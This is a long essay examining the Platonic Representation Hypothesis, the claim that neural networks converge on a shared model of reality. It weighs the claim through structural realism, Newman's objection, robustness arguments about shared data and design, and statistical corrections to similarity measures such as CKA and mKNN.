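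One of the captions reads "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction, the language model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction to see, it wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours were other plates of food. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the score, so visual vocabulary alone was not enough. Much of what a vision model captures can therefore be recovered from text. But the score depends on the instruction given to the language model, which makes it harder to say that a network has a single representation, or that there is a single measure of how similar two networks are.

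Some systems may have no reason to converge. A program that predicts protein shapes may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and for a narrow job the best solution can be a shortcut that ignores most of reality. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that have to do well on many tasks. They also admit that they have not found the same convergence in every field. Robotics, for example, still has no standard way of representing the state of the world, which they think is partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the data.

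Huh and colleagues' remaining worry is that researchers may be causing the convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as humans do, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Networks might therefore grow alike because their makers have similar aims and equipment. Huh and colleagues give this possibility only one paragraph, which is rather little, because it would explain the agreement among networks without reference to the structure of the world.

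Critics have objected most strongly to the choice of data. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four researchers and is one of Koepke's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain much the same information by design. He said most of what we encounter in the world is harder to translate between images and text, which is why people visit museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago said more generally that a result on one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one.

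Isola accepts that the question is far from settled. He explains agreement between a language model and a vision model by saying that "they're both shadows of the same world". He also finds the cases in which networks converge more compelling than those in which they may not, because "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". This is a sensible way to choose what to study, since Perrin would have made no progress by cataloguing how resin differs from air, but it is a riskier way to weigh evidence. Perrin's routes to Avogadro's number persuaded people because each could have given a different answer, and because he and his colleagues investigated the discrepancies until they could explain them. The alignment score of 0.16 leaves many discrepancies, and the hypothesis depends on whether they come from thin captions, a poor measure or two different ways of organising the world.

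## The view that only relations converge

Even if the score had been 1 instead of 0.16, with every vision model and every language model giving each input the same neighbours, the result would concern only relations among inputs, because a kernel contains only relations. Similarly, a table of straight-line distances between towns is enough to draw a map of them, except for which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image, but it contains no information about what a town is.

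One can therefore accept that networks agree and still deny that they have found a model of reality. On this view, the networks share a set of relations, and concluding that those relations describe the world requires a further argument.

### A changing practice

*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 workshop paper, accepts both the convergence and the mathematics of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and objects only that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from them. Researchers compare networks through their kernels, and the proof ends in a statistic about which observations occur together. Neither step needs an ideal reality behind the data. Huh and colleagues nearly grant this in a footnote, suggesting that if events are only labels for observations, the joint distribution of those labels could itself be the Platonic reality.

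The alternative comes from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that chess, football and patience have no single feature in common that makes them all games, only overlapping similarities, like those among members of a family. According to *Reality and Practice*, such overlaps hold our categories together, and we keep the categories because they are useful summaries. Pictures and words correspond because people use them together, within limits set by the physical world. On this view, the arrangement on which networks converge reflects that practice at one point in time, and the practice keeps changing.

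If this is right, part of the arrangement should change as people's habits change. In an arrangement learned from pictures and text from 1960, a telephone would probably be near a hall table, whereas in one learned from today's it would be near a camera. But the arrangement of colours learned from neighbouring pixels would presumably be much the same in both years. The account therefore relies heavily on the physical limits, and a realist could accept that human practice explains where the telephone is placed and still ask what explains the arrangement of the colours.

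*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws instead on Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus* and makes the bolder claim that all modalities converge towards the arrangement found in language. Researchers can at least measure how language models arrange things, which they cannot do for "the statistical structure of reality". If the claim is true, networks are converging on the way people describe the world.

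### What a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think the trouble starts with the word "representation". Engineers use it for any internal encoding that helps with a task. In the philosophy of mind, a representation has content, meaning that it is about something and can therefore be wrong about it.

It is hard to say what gives a state its content. A brain state that becomes active whenever a dog is in view is caused partly by the dog, but also by the light reflected from the dog and the pattern on the retina, so we can't tell from causation alone which of them the state is about. If a horse in bad light also activates the state, we want to say that the brain has mistaken a horse for a dog. Yet the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in bad light", and if that is its content, the brain made no mistake. The philosopher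 Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Similarity scores don't distinguish shared errors from shared accuracy. If two networks both place a badly lit horse among the dogs, their mKNN score goes up, just as it would if both had placed it among the horses.

One well-known response ties content to function. In teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and in the classical versions that function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a problem for these theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so these theories imply that it has no thoughts about anything. Language models did not evolve either. Nicholas Shea's broader theory allows learning and feedback to supply the function, so networks could have content. But what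 a state represents would then depend partly on how later parts of the system use it, which a table of similarities leaves out. Landau and Keren therefore recommend tracing what each component of a network does in a particular task.

They acknowledge a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations, leaving the nature of reality open. They argue against the stronger reading, which they think Huh and colleagues invite by citing convergent realism. Their argument against that reading seems right. It is less damaging to someone who cares only about relations, because a table of distances between towns can be accurate even if nobody can say what a town is. But that person still has to specify which relation in the world the table should match.

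Landau and Keren also see a practical case of the disjunction problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which found that larger networks can score as more similar merely because of their size. The connection is rather loose, because even a score fully corrected for chance would not show what the shared structure is about.

### Fresnel's equations without the ether

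Philosophers of science had already developed a realism about relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), John Worrall introduced it into the current debate in 1989 to reconcile the realists' argument from the success of science with historical objections like Laudan's. Worrall proposed that we should believe theories' claims about structure and suspend belief about the rest.

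His main example is the ether, which was also one of Laudan's. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid that fills space, and worked out how much of it a surface reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, his result was

reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. If light arrives at 45° on ordinary glass, r is about 28° and the ratio is about −0.30. Squaring it gives the share of the energy that the glass reflects, about 9 per cent. Maxwell's later theory has no vibrating solid, and the amplitudes in it are strengths of an electric field. The equation is the same, and so is the 9 per cent. Worrall described the continuity as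 "one of form or structure, not of content".

Few cases are this clear. The phlogiston theory, another of Laudan's examples, passed no equations on to later chemistry, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes continuity even there. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought burning released it, whereas Lavoisier thought burning used up oxygen. But both sides classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals (heating them until they turn to powder) as one kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse.

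The networks' agreement looks more like the chemists' than like Fresnel's and Maxwell's. Gröger and colleagues' Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that networks agree only on which inputs are near which. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also reports agreement in the large-scale pattern of connections, but much less in the distances. If that is right, networks share a classification but little that could be called a quantitative law.

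Worrall traced his view to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who took objective reality to be "what is common to many thinking beings and could be common to all". With networks in place of thinking beings, this is close to the idea that convergence reveals reality. The machine-learning paper *Against All Likelihood* (2026) appeals to Poincaré and structural realism in defining truth through mechanisms that stay the same. Poincaré also shows that a structuralist can accept Perrin's evidence for atoms. He opposed atomism until Perrin's experiments convinced him, and he still held that we know things in themselves only through their relations.

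The survival of structure could also have a more ordinary explanation. Stemeroff (2022) warns that one could dismiss this survival, in Stathis Psillos's words, as "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice" unless it shows that the old and new theories represent the same reality. A structural idealist would go further, saying that people impose the structure on their experience. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classified three of five machine-learning papers as idealist in this sense and none as structural realist. This is very little evidence about the field, since one person judged all five papers and none was about convergence.

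### Newman's objection

The hardest objection to structural realism is much older than Worrall's paper. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that all we know about the world beyond our perceptions is its structure. The mathematician Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this amounts to knowing almost nothing.

Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's sense, if we can pair off their members so that related things in one always correspond to related things in the other. Newman gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a very different relation from knowing someone.

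Now suppose that a network assigns these similarities to four items:

| | dog | wolf | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| wolf | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| bus | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The structure is two close pairs. A cautious realist might say only that the animals and vehicles themselves stand in some relation with this structure. But a spoon, the Moon, a left shoe and the number seven also do, because we can define a relation that holds between the spoon and the Moon, between the shoe and the number seven, and between no others.

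This is legitimate, at least on the usual mathematical definition, by which a relation is just a set of pairs and exists as soon as its members do. Four items make six pairs, and each pair can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 relations among them, covering every possible pattern. The realist's statement therefore rules out only a world with fewer than four things. In Newman's words, "Any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure W", as long as there are the right number of them.

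It also follows that no network could be wrong. If another network grouped the dog with the car and the wolf with the bus, some relation among the four would have that structure too.

The natural answer is that an arbitrary list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman anticipated this and pointed out that real relations are easy to find. For example, households often own a dog or a car, but hardly ever a wolf or a bus. "Alike in whether a household would normally own one" is a real relation, and it gives exactly the pairs the second network chose. The realist could insist that only important relations count, but Newman replied that we can't judge a relation's importance if all we know is which things it holds between.

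William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied the objection to whole theories in 1985. They considered rewriting a theory by replacing every term for something unobservable with "there is something that …". If the original theory is consistent, they argued, the rewritten one is true as long as its observable consequences are true and the world contains enough things. A realist who believes only the rewritten theory therefore believes little more than its observable consequences.

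The same argument applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If Z, the world behind the images and text, can be any set of labels, as the footnote allows, then Z could be the serial numbers of the image-caption pairs. The pairs can be numbered whatever the world is like, so the hypothesis would be only about images and text.

### Relations tied to particular inputs

Newman's own paper suggests a reply, because he thought that statements about structure do matter when they concern "a given, definite, relation". Comparisons between networks are of this kind. The relation in each network is the inner product it computes for these particular inputs, and nobody can redefine it afterwards to improve the match. The experimenters also fix in advance which caption goes with which image. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares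 language models' word vectors with human brain responses, answers Newman by arguing that a shared structure is trivial only if one merely posits that some relation has it.

In the four-item example, a second network that paired the items at random would have a one-in-three chance of choosing the same pairs. The Wikipedia images and captions could likewise have scored no better than chance, so the comparison could have failed, as van Fraassen's condition requires.

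Researchers can match images with words even without being given the pairing. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues searched for the pairing that best lined up a vision model's similarities with a language model's. Ten categories can be paired with ten words in 3,628,800 ways. In a small test, the search paired up to 100 per cent of them correctly. An image classifier built on the same idea, with no paired examples, was right 51.1 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. In another experiment, Aho and colleagues used known pairs of words and images to match two new words with two new images. Accuracy was about 80 per cent with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83, against 50 per cent by chance. None of this could work if the similarities in images and in words were arbitrary.

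So the reply succeeds for agreement between networks. To extend it to the world, we need a definite relation there as well. Newman thought Russell could rescue his theory by admitting that we directly understand what it means for two events to happen near each other, a relation Newman called "causal proximity". The proof by Huh and colleagues uses a relation of this sort, since it counts events that fall within the same window of time. As long as those events are real occurrences and not only labels, the idealised hypothesis makes a substantial claim about the world. But as Newman warned, someone who admits direct knowledge of one relation can no longer say that we know only structure, and has to explain why there are no further exceptions.

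The experiments with images and captions specify no such relation in the world. Researchers compared one network's table with another's, and nobody counted how often the events themselves occurred together. The test with colours came closer, because distance between pixels is a definite relation and researchers counted co-occurrences without using a network, although they still counted them in photographs. For most of the evidence, the claim that some relation in the world explains the agreement is as empty as Newman said, until someone specifies the relation.

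Some philosophers would limit the candidates to natural or causally significant relations. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi defended structural realism in this way, and Demopoulos objected that theories can make significant claims about unnatural relations too. The networks are relevant to this dispute. Household ownership is as real a relation as biological kind, but if many networks put the dog with the wolf and few put it with the car, something must favour one relation over the other. Dogs and wolves may really be more alike, or people may more often photograph and write about them in ways that bring out the likeness. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure is real but reject the Platonic conclusion, because the structure might come from the training algorithms, the way human brains process information or conditions peculiar to Earth.

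A fairly modest realism is still available, which holds that some inputs are alike because of regularities that do not depend on any particular network, and that different learners can detect these regularities. This is a form of epistemic structural realism, the view that we can know only relations. Ontic structural realists make the stronger claim that relations are what fundamentally exists, but agreement among networks gives no reason to accept it.

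Even the modest version has less structure to appeal to than Worrall had. Fresnel's equation predicts how much light a piece of glass would reflect if tilted to an angle nobody had tried. A network can place a new photograph among old ones by similarity, but we can't infer from those similarities what would happen if someone changed the things in the picture. Ontic structural realists such as James Ladyman think the structure that matters consists of facts about what would happen. They also say that Newman's objection doesn't apply to their view, because a relation of this kind is more than a set of pairs. To find out whether networks share this kind of structure, researchers would have to change something in the scene and compare how the networks' representations respond.

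## The view that convergence reflects shared data, sensors and design

Two networks may both represent dogs as similar to wolves because they learned from people who photograph, describe and label the two animals in similar ways, and because engineers designed both networks in much the same way. If these shared influences would have produced the agreement regardless of what the animals are like, the agreement is not evidence about the animals.

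### When agreement counts as evidence

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods lead to it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, found this idea in many sciences, and every version of it requires methods that are at least partly independent. Investigators who wrongly assume their methods are independent get what he calls "illusory robustness".

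His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others, and not only some individuals. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter. When the biologist Michael Wade tested it in laboratory populations of flour beetles, it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade went back to the twelve models and found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which alone counted strongly against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One assumption let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, which leaves out the more powerful source of selection.

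Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so they had no wish to bias the result. Wimsatt blames their habit, shared with the sceptics, of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

A small extension of the earlier calculation for Perrin's thirteen routes shows how much damage a shared fault can do. Let p again be the chance that a route lands in a given narrow band when there is nothing to find, and let s be the chance that all the routes share a fault that makes them agree. The chance that n routes agree when there is nothing to find is then

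s + (1 − s) · p^(n−1)

With p at one in ten and no possibility of a shared fault, the probability for thirteen routes was one in a trillion. If s, the chance of a shared fault, is 5 per cent, that probability rises to 5 per cent. It is already down to about 6 per cent with three routes, so the other ten make little difference. For the same reason, comparing 78 vision models instead of three adds little if all 78 might share the same fault. Adding one network that could not share it would be more useful.

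Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked the idea more directly, targeting the ecologist Richard Levins, who had written that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". As Weisberg (2005) explains in *Robustness Analysis*, they pointed out that a conclusion shared by several models is sure to be true only if at least one of the models is true. Models in ecology are nearly always simplified and therefore false, and Orzack and Sober argued that agreement among false models is no evidence. Levins replied that biologists use observation both to choose the assumptions the models share and to test the predictions.

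Weisberg's answer is to look for the common structure that produces the shared result. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab), where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and a and b describe the hunting. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the predators decline and the prey, surprisingly, increase. The prey still gain relative to the predators when biologists add a limit on the prey population or on the predators' appetite. Biologists have therefore established the conditional claim that if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, a general pesticide favours the prey. Agreement among networks might also establish only a conditional claim, that if networks share data and design, their representations converge.

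Networks have one advantage over ecologists' models, a causal link to their subject. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which read 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way, and the person's weight explains the readings because it causes them. A theoretical model's conclusion is not caused by its subject in this way. A trained network is closer to the scales, since light from a real dog helped produce the photographs it learned from. But for most networks the causal chain also runs through a person who chose to take the picture or write the sentence, and Harris notes that the argument fails if the scales share a systematic error.

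Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that the usual probabilistic definitions of diversity miss the kind that matters, and prefers an account based on elimination. Roughly, a new route to a result is valuable if it rules out an explanation that the earlier routes left open. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sees limits to what this account can do for theoretical models. It is still a sensible rule for networks, because we can list many of the things they share and ask which comparison would rule out each one as the explanation for convergence.

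### What the networks have in common

Language models from rival companies are trained on much of the same data, because their developers draw on the same large web crawls, Wikipedia and public collections of code. The original comparison of language with vision used captions from Wikipedia, which may well have been in the language models' training data. This overlap could explain much of the agreement between two language models, but it explains less directly why a language model agrees with a vision model trained only on images.

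A more promising explanation is that human experience shapes the data. Ramidi and Scharp quote Anders Søgaard's observation that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. Someone describing a hike will probably mention a mountain, a trail and camping, and a photographer on the same hike will probably photograph mountains and trails. On Ramidi and Scharp's account, patterns in the world cause patterns in human experience, which cause patterns in texts, images and recordings. Networks trained on any of these then share a structure, but it is the structure of the world as people experience it.

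Dragons show why the human link matters. The word for "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including the words for serpent and monster, and networks place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents, though no dragon caused either pattern. A realist could fairly say that artists gave dragons the bodies of real reptiles, but the likeness still reached the networks through the artists. The proof by Huh and colleagues has trouble with such cases because it treats every word and image as an observation of an event, and the only events here are people telling stories or drawing pictures.

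Sensors narrow the data further. Ordinary cameras record roughly the band of light that human eyes detect, from 380 to 780 nanometres. Photographers usually hold them at eye level, and the common JPEG format discards details that people rarely notice. Engineers chose the sampling rates of audio recordings to suit human hearing. Ramidi and Scharp point out that a flying or deep-sea species would take pictures from different angles and in different colours.

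The networks also share design features. The language models and the DINOv2 vision models are all transformers, and many networks learn by similar methods. One standard way of learning word vectors in effect compresses a table of which words occur together. Contrastive training pulls matching items together and spreads the rest over the surface of a sphere. Ramidi and Scharp worry that such methods impose a uniform shape on very different data, much as a ZIP archive gives a spreadsheet and a photograph the same format.

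This worry is stronger within a modality than across modalities. Two vision networks receive the same pixels, and similar designs may simplify them in the same way. But a photograph of a bridge and the caption "a bridge at dusk" have no surface form in common for a training method to preserve. A shared method might explain why an image network and a text network both spread their vectors evenly, but explaining why the photograph and the caption have some of the same neighbours also requires appealing to the data.

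Researchers' aims are the hardest factor to assess. Developers keep the networks that do well on tests, and people write those tests and supply the answers. A network that sorted animals in an accurate but unfamiliar way might score badly and never be released. The networks available for comparison would then resemble one another partly because developers had discarded the rest. Huh and colleagues mention the pressure towards human-like reasoning but do not estimate its size. Wimsatt's biologists are a warning, because they built the same bias into their models even though they disagreed about the answer.

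### Converging on the human-scale world

Together, these causes suggest that networks converge on the statistics of the world at human scale. Photographs and texts are mostly about things that people can see, handle or talk about, such as dogs and chairs, and rarely about quarks. Networks that learn from them, with similar biases toward simple solutions, could all develop the same representation even if networks trained on cosmological data or quantum simulations would develop quite different ones.

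Training on more kinds of data would only partly answer this objection. A network trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together would no longer be confined to what people notice, but people built the instruments that collected the data, decided where to point them and judged what counted as noise. Physicists, for example, ran the Large Hadron Collider at very high energies partly because their theory led them to expect the Higgs boson there.

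If human involvement were enough to discredit agreement, though, it would also discredit Perrin's results, since people built all his instruments. People also designed the search for the Higgs boson, but it could still have found nothing. A shared factor undermines agreement if it would have produced the same agreement had the world been different. The choice to photograph dogs and not quarks mostly limits what networks can be right about, and it doesn't make dogs any less real.

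Even data from every scale might not fit into a single arrangement. Engineers can treat light as rays when they design a lens, but ray optics predicts infinite brightness where many rays bunch together. Real light forms fringes there, which only the wave theory explains. If physics is a patchwork of theories that each work at their own scale, a network trained on everything may end up with a patchwork too. Realists can accept this as long as the theories explain one another's successes, as wave optics largely does for ray optics. It is a bigger problem for the idea of one final representation.

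### Different senses, different worlds

Koepke and colleagues reject the idea of a single representation for another reason. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who, with Georg Kriszat, argued in 1934 that every organism lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of gradients of warmth and a bat's consists of echoes, so the two may overlap only slightly even if the animals live in the same wood.

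On this view, images and text carry different information, as different senses do. For a captioned photograph of a car, given enough alternatives, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model may be a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Neither match is a mistake. Text can also express negation and abstraction more easily than photographs can, and photographs record texture and layout that few captions describe.

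The argument depends on distinguishing missing information from differences in organisation. Longer captions narrow the gap between the modalities only up to a point, so Koepke and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to organisation. The models share broad categories but order the items within a category differently. They conclude that a score across modalities measures "translation between two differently organized maps".

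A railway map and a relief map of the same country are organised differently, but both can be accurate. The Umwelt argument is therefore a good objection to the claim that every modality leads to the same representation, but not to the claim that every modality carries information about the same world. The models do agree on broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues say is "expected from overlapping internet data". That is plausible, but we would also expect the models to agree if broad categories such as cars and dogs simply differ a great deal.

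### Pictures, words and the people who make both

The realist's best reply is still that vision models and language models form similar representations, which the quirks of photographs or text cannot explain. Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half calls it obviously wrong.

But the comparison doesn't remove quirks that come from people, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Suppose that in some valley one scene in ten contains a deer and one in ten contains a rainbow, and that the two are independent. Both then appear in one scene in a hundred, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero. Now suppose that people photograph only scenes with at least one of the two, which make up 19 per cent of all scenes. Among the photographs, deer and rainbows each appear in 0.10/0.19, or about 53 per cent, and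 both appear in 0.01/0.19, or about 5 per cent. The PMI is now

log [ 0.053 / (0.53 × 0.53) ] ≈ log 0.19 ≈ −1.66

People's choices of which scenes to photograph can make it seem that deer are less likely to appear when there is a rainbow. If people write about the same scenes, the text contains the same false pattern. A vision model and a language model could then learn exactly the same pattern with no images or documents in common.

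Efros's simpler version of this objection applies to the Wikipedia test. Because editors chose each caption to go with its image, the test favours subjects that people find easy to both show in pictures and describe in words.

### Learners that share less

A realist expects learners' representations to remain similar as the learners share less of their data, sensors and design, provided they still receive enough information about the same things. Someone who attributes the similarity to one of these shared causes expects it to fall when researchers remove that cause. Ramidi and Scharp propose several comparisons that could test these predictions, including ones that use text from different cultures, recordings from the brains of other primates, and simulated worlds.

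| Comparison | What it removes | What the learners still share |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs and objectives, same data | A common training method | All the data |
| Text from cultures with little contact | Common documents and customs | Human bodies and senses |
| Images from unattended cameras, ordinary text | Photographers' choice of scene | Cameras built for human eyes |
| Human text, recordings from monkeys' brains | Human authorship on one side | Life on Earth, primate ancestry |
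| Images and text generated from a simulated world | Human choice of scene, if the simulator samples at random | Whatever the programmers built in |

Either side could explain away an unwelcome result. If similarity falls, the realist can say that the learners no longer had the same information. If it survives, the other side can point to something the learners still share, ultimately that all our data come from Earth. Ramidi and Scharp accept this last possibility and wonder whether an alien intelligence would learn an arrangement that matches ours.

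The simulated world is the most useful test because its programmers know which factors generated the images and the text. They can add noise to one modality or remove part of its data, then check whether the networks still recover those factors. They can also measure how much information the learners share, which would make it harder for a realist to blame a failure to converge on missing information after the fact.

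Similar representations also appear in models trained on scientific data rather than photographs and fiction. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven models organise atomic environments in similar ways, and The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* describes a similar finding across 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Photographs and fiction can't explain this agreement, but it may still reflect the methods and assumptions of the scientists who produced the data.

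## Does the measured similarity survive correction?

We don't need a shared world or shared photographers to explain any agreement among networks that comes from how researchers measured it. A similarity score can be high for two networks that have nothing in common, or low for two that do the same job equally well. In 2026, four groups of researchers re-examined the original comparison of vision with language, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile at first.

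### Early doubts about CKA

Researchers had reasons to distrust centered kernel alignment (CKA) before the Platonic Representation Hypothesis existed. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that do not. They took a layer of the language model BERT and deleted its principal components, the directions along which its vectors vary, starting with those along which they vary least. For comparison, they measured the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random weights. In the last layer, they had to delete 97 per cent of the components before CKA showed a difference that large. By then, a simple classifier using this layer to judge the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent accuracy (guessing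 would give 50). The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, showed the damage somewhat earlier, when about 85 per cent of the components had been deleted.

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took the vectors that an image classifier assigned to 10,000 photographs and moved some of them far away without crossing the boundaries between classes. The same linear classifier sorted both the original and the altered vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the CKA between them dropped to nearly zero. Moving a single vector far enough also made the score drop sharply. They then retrained a network so that the table of CKA scores between its layers formed a picture of a Christmas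 tree, a goblin or a carrot, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

These manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures together rather than abandoning CKA. A more ordinary problem arises without any manipulation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated data when the vectors are long and the inputs are few.

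### Why unrelated networks score above zero

With only two inputs, linear CKA is always 1, provided each network maps them to different vectors. Centring places the two vectors at equal distances on opposite sides of their mean, so the two networks' centred kernels are identical up to scale. CKA can also be close to 1 with a thousand inputs if the networks produce random vectors with many thousands of independent entries, because such vectors are all nearly the same distance apart. The centred kernel then has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values close to zero everywhere else, so any two unrelated networks of this kind have almost the same kernel up to scale.

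Gröger and colleagues worked out the size of the effect. Take one entry from network A's vectors and one from network B's, and suppose that they are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1. Over n inputs their covariance will rarely be exactly zero, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). If the vectors have d_A and d_B entries, there are d_A · d_B such pairs, and the squares add up on average to

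d_A · d_B / (n − 1)

This sum is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant that cancels. Dividing by the denominator gives a chance score that grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width of the networks (the length of their vectors). If both networks have d independent entries of equal variance, the chance score is about d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for vectors of 192 entries and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192. These two widths roughly span the range in the comparison of vision with language. Real networks have lower chance scores because many of their entries vary together, but wider networks still tend to have higher chance scores than narrower ones.

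For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), the chance score does not depend on width, and in the original comparison it was just under 0.01.

Depth introduces another bias, because researchers usually report only the score of the best-matching pair of layers. A network with 12 layers and one with 24 have 288 pairs of layers. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of a misleadingly high score, and the pairs were independent, there would be a 94 per cent chance of at least one such score. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers. Since larger models are usually both wider and deeper, their raw CKA scores could rise with size even if their representations were no more alike.

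### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by measuring how high the score gets when there is nothing to find. Their method, called calibration, works as follows for images and captions:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each belongs to a random image, using the same shuffle in every layer, and again keep the highest score.
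3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, pool the results with T, and find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the pooled scores exceed.
4. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.60 into 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, but into 0.59 if the threshold is 0.02. A perfect score stays at 1. On unrelated random data, raw CKA rose with width and depth, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

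The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which isn't always true. In a recording of brain activity, for example, each moment resembles the next, and a shuffle destroys that continuity along with the pairing. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of such recordings, instead slides one sequence along the other, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This breaks the pairing but keeps the continuity, which makes it a stricter test.

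Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision with language on 204 pairs of models, using the same kind of captioned Wikipedia images as the original, and measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's skill. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but left it near 0.85 for mKNN. They found the same contrast between CKA and mKNN when they compared language models with video models.

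These results led Gröger and colleagues to propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. (The name refers to Aristotle's treatment of relations in the *Categories*.) A version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the networks seem to agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. Networks with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but sharing neighbours still leaves room for quite different arrangements.

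The correction weakens the original case less than one might expect. Huh and colleagues had already set CKA aside and relied on mKNN, which calibration barely changes. A correlation of 0.45 also still indicates some relationship. But the correction removes the easiest argument for a shared overall layout, which was that CKA rises as models improve.

Similarity between networks of the same modality seems to survive correction better. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compared 12 vision networks of varied design on more than 13,000 photographs and found that their shared structure remained after calibration with both CKA and mKNN. The contrast between neighbours and overall layout is less clear in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which compared how 14 models arrange the same 75 behaviours. Over the 91 pairs of models, calibrated representational similarity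 analysis (RSA), which uses every pairwise distance, rose with the models' capability more clearly than mKNN did (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.40), but CKA did not rise. Whether similarity in overall layout still rises with capability after calibration may therefore depend on the measure.

### A larger collection of images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1 per cent. In a collection that small, the nearest picture to a lighthouse might be a church because there is no other lighthouse. An image network and a text network could both match the lighthouse to the church, yet match it to different lighthouses in a larger collection that contained a hundred of them.

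Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original 1,024 items as queries and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in one of 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the matches that remained were near-duplicates the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

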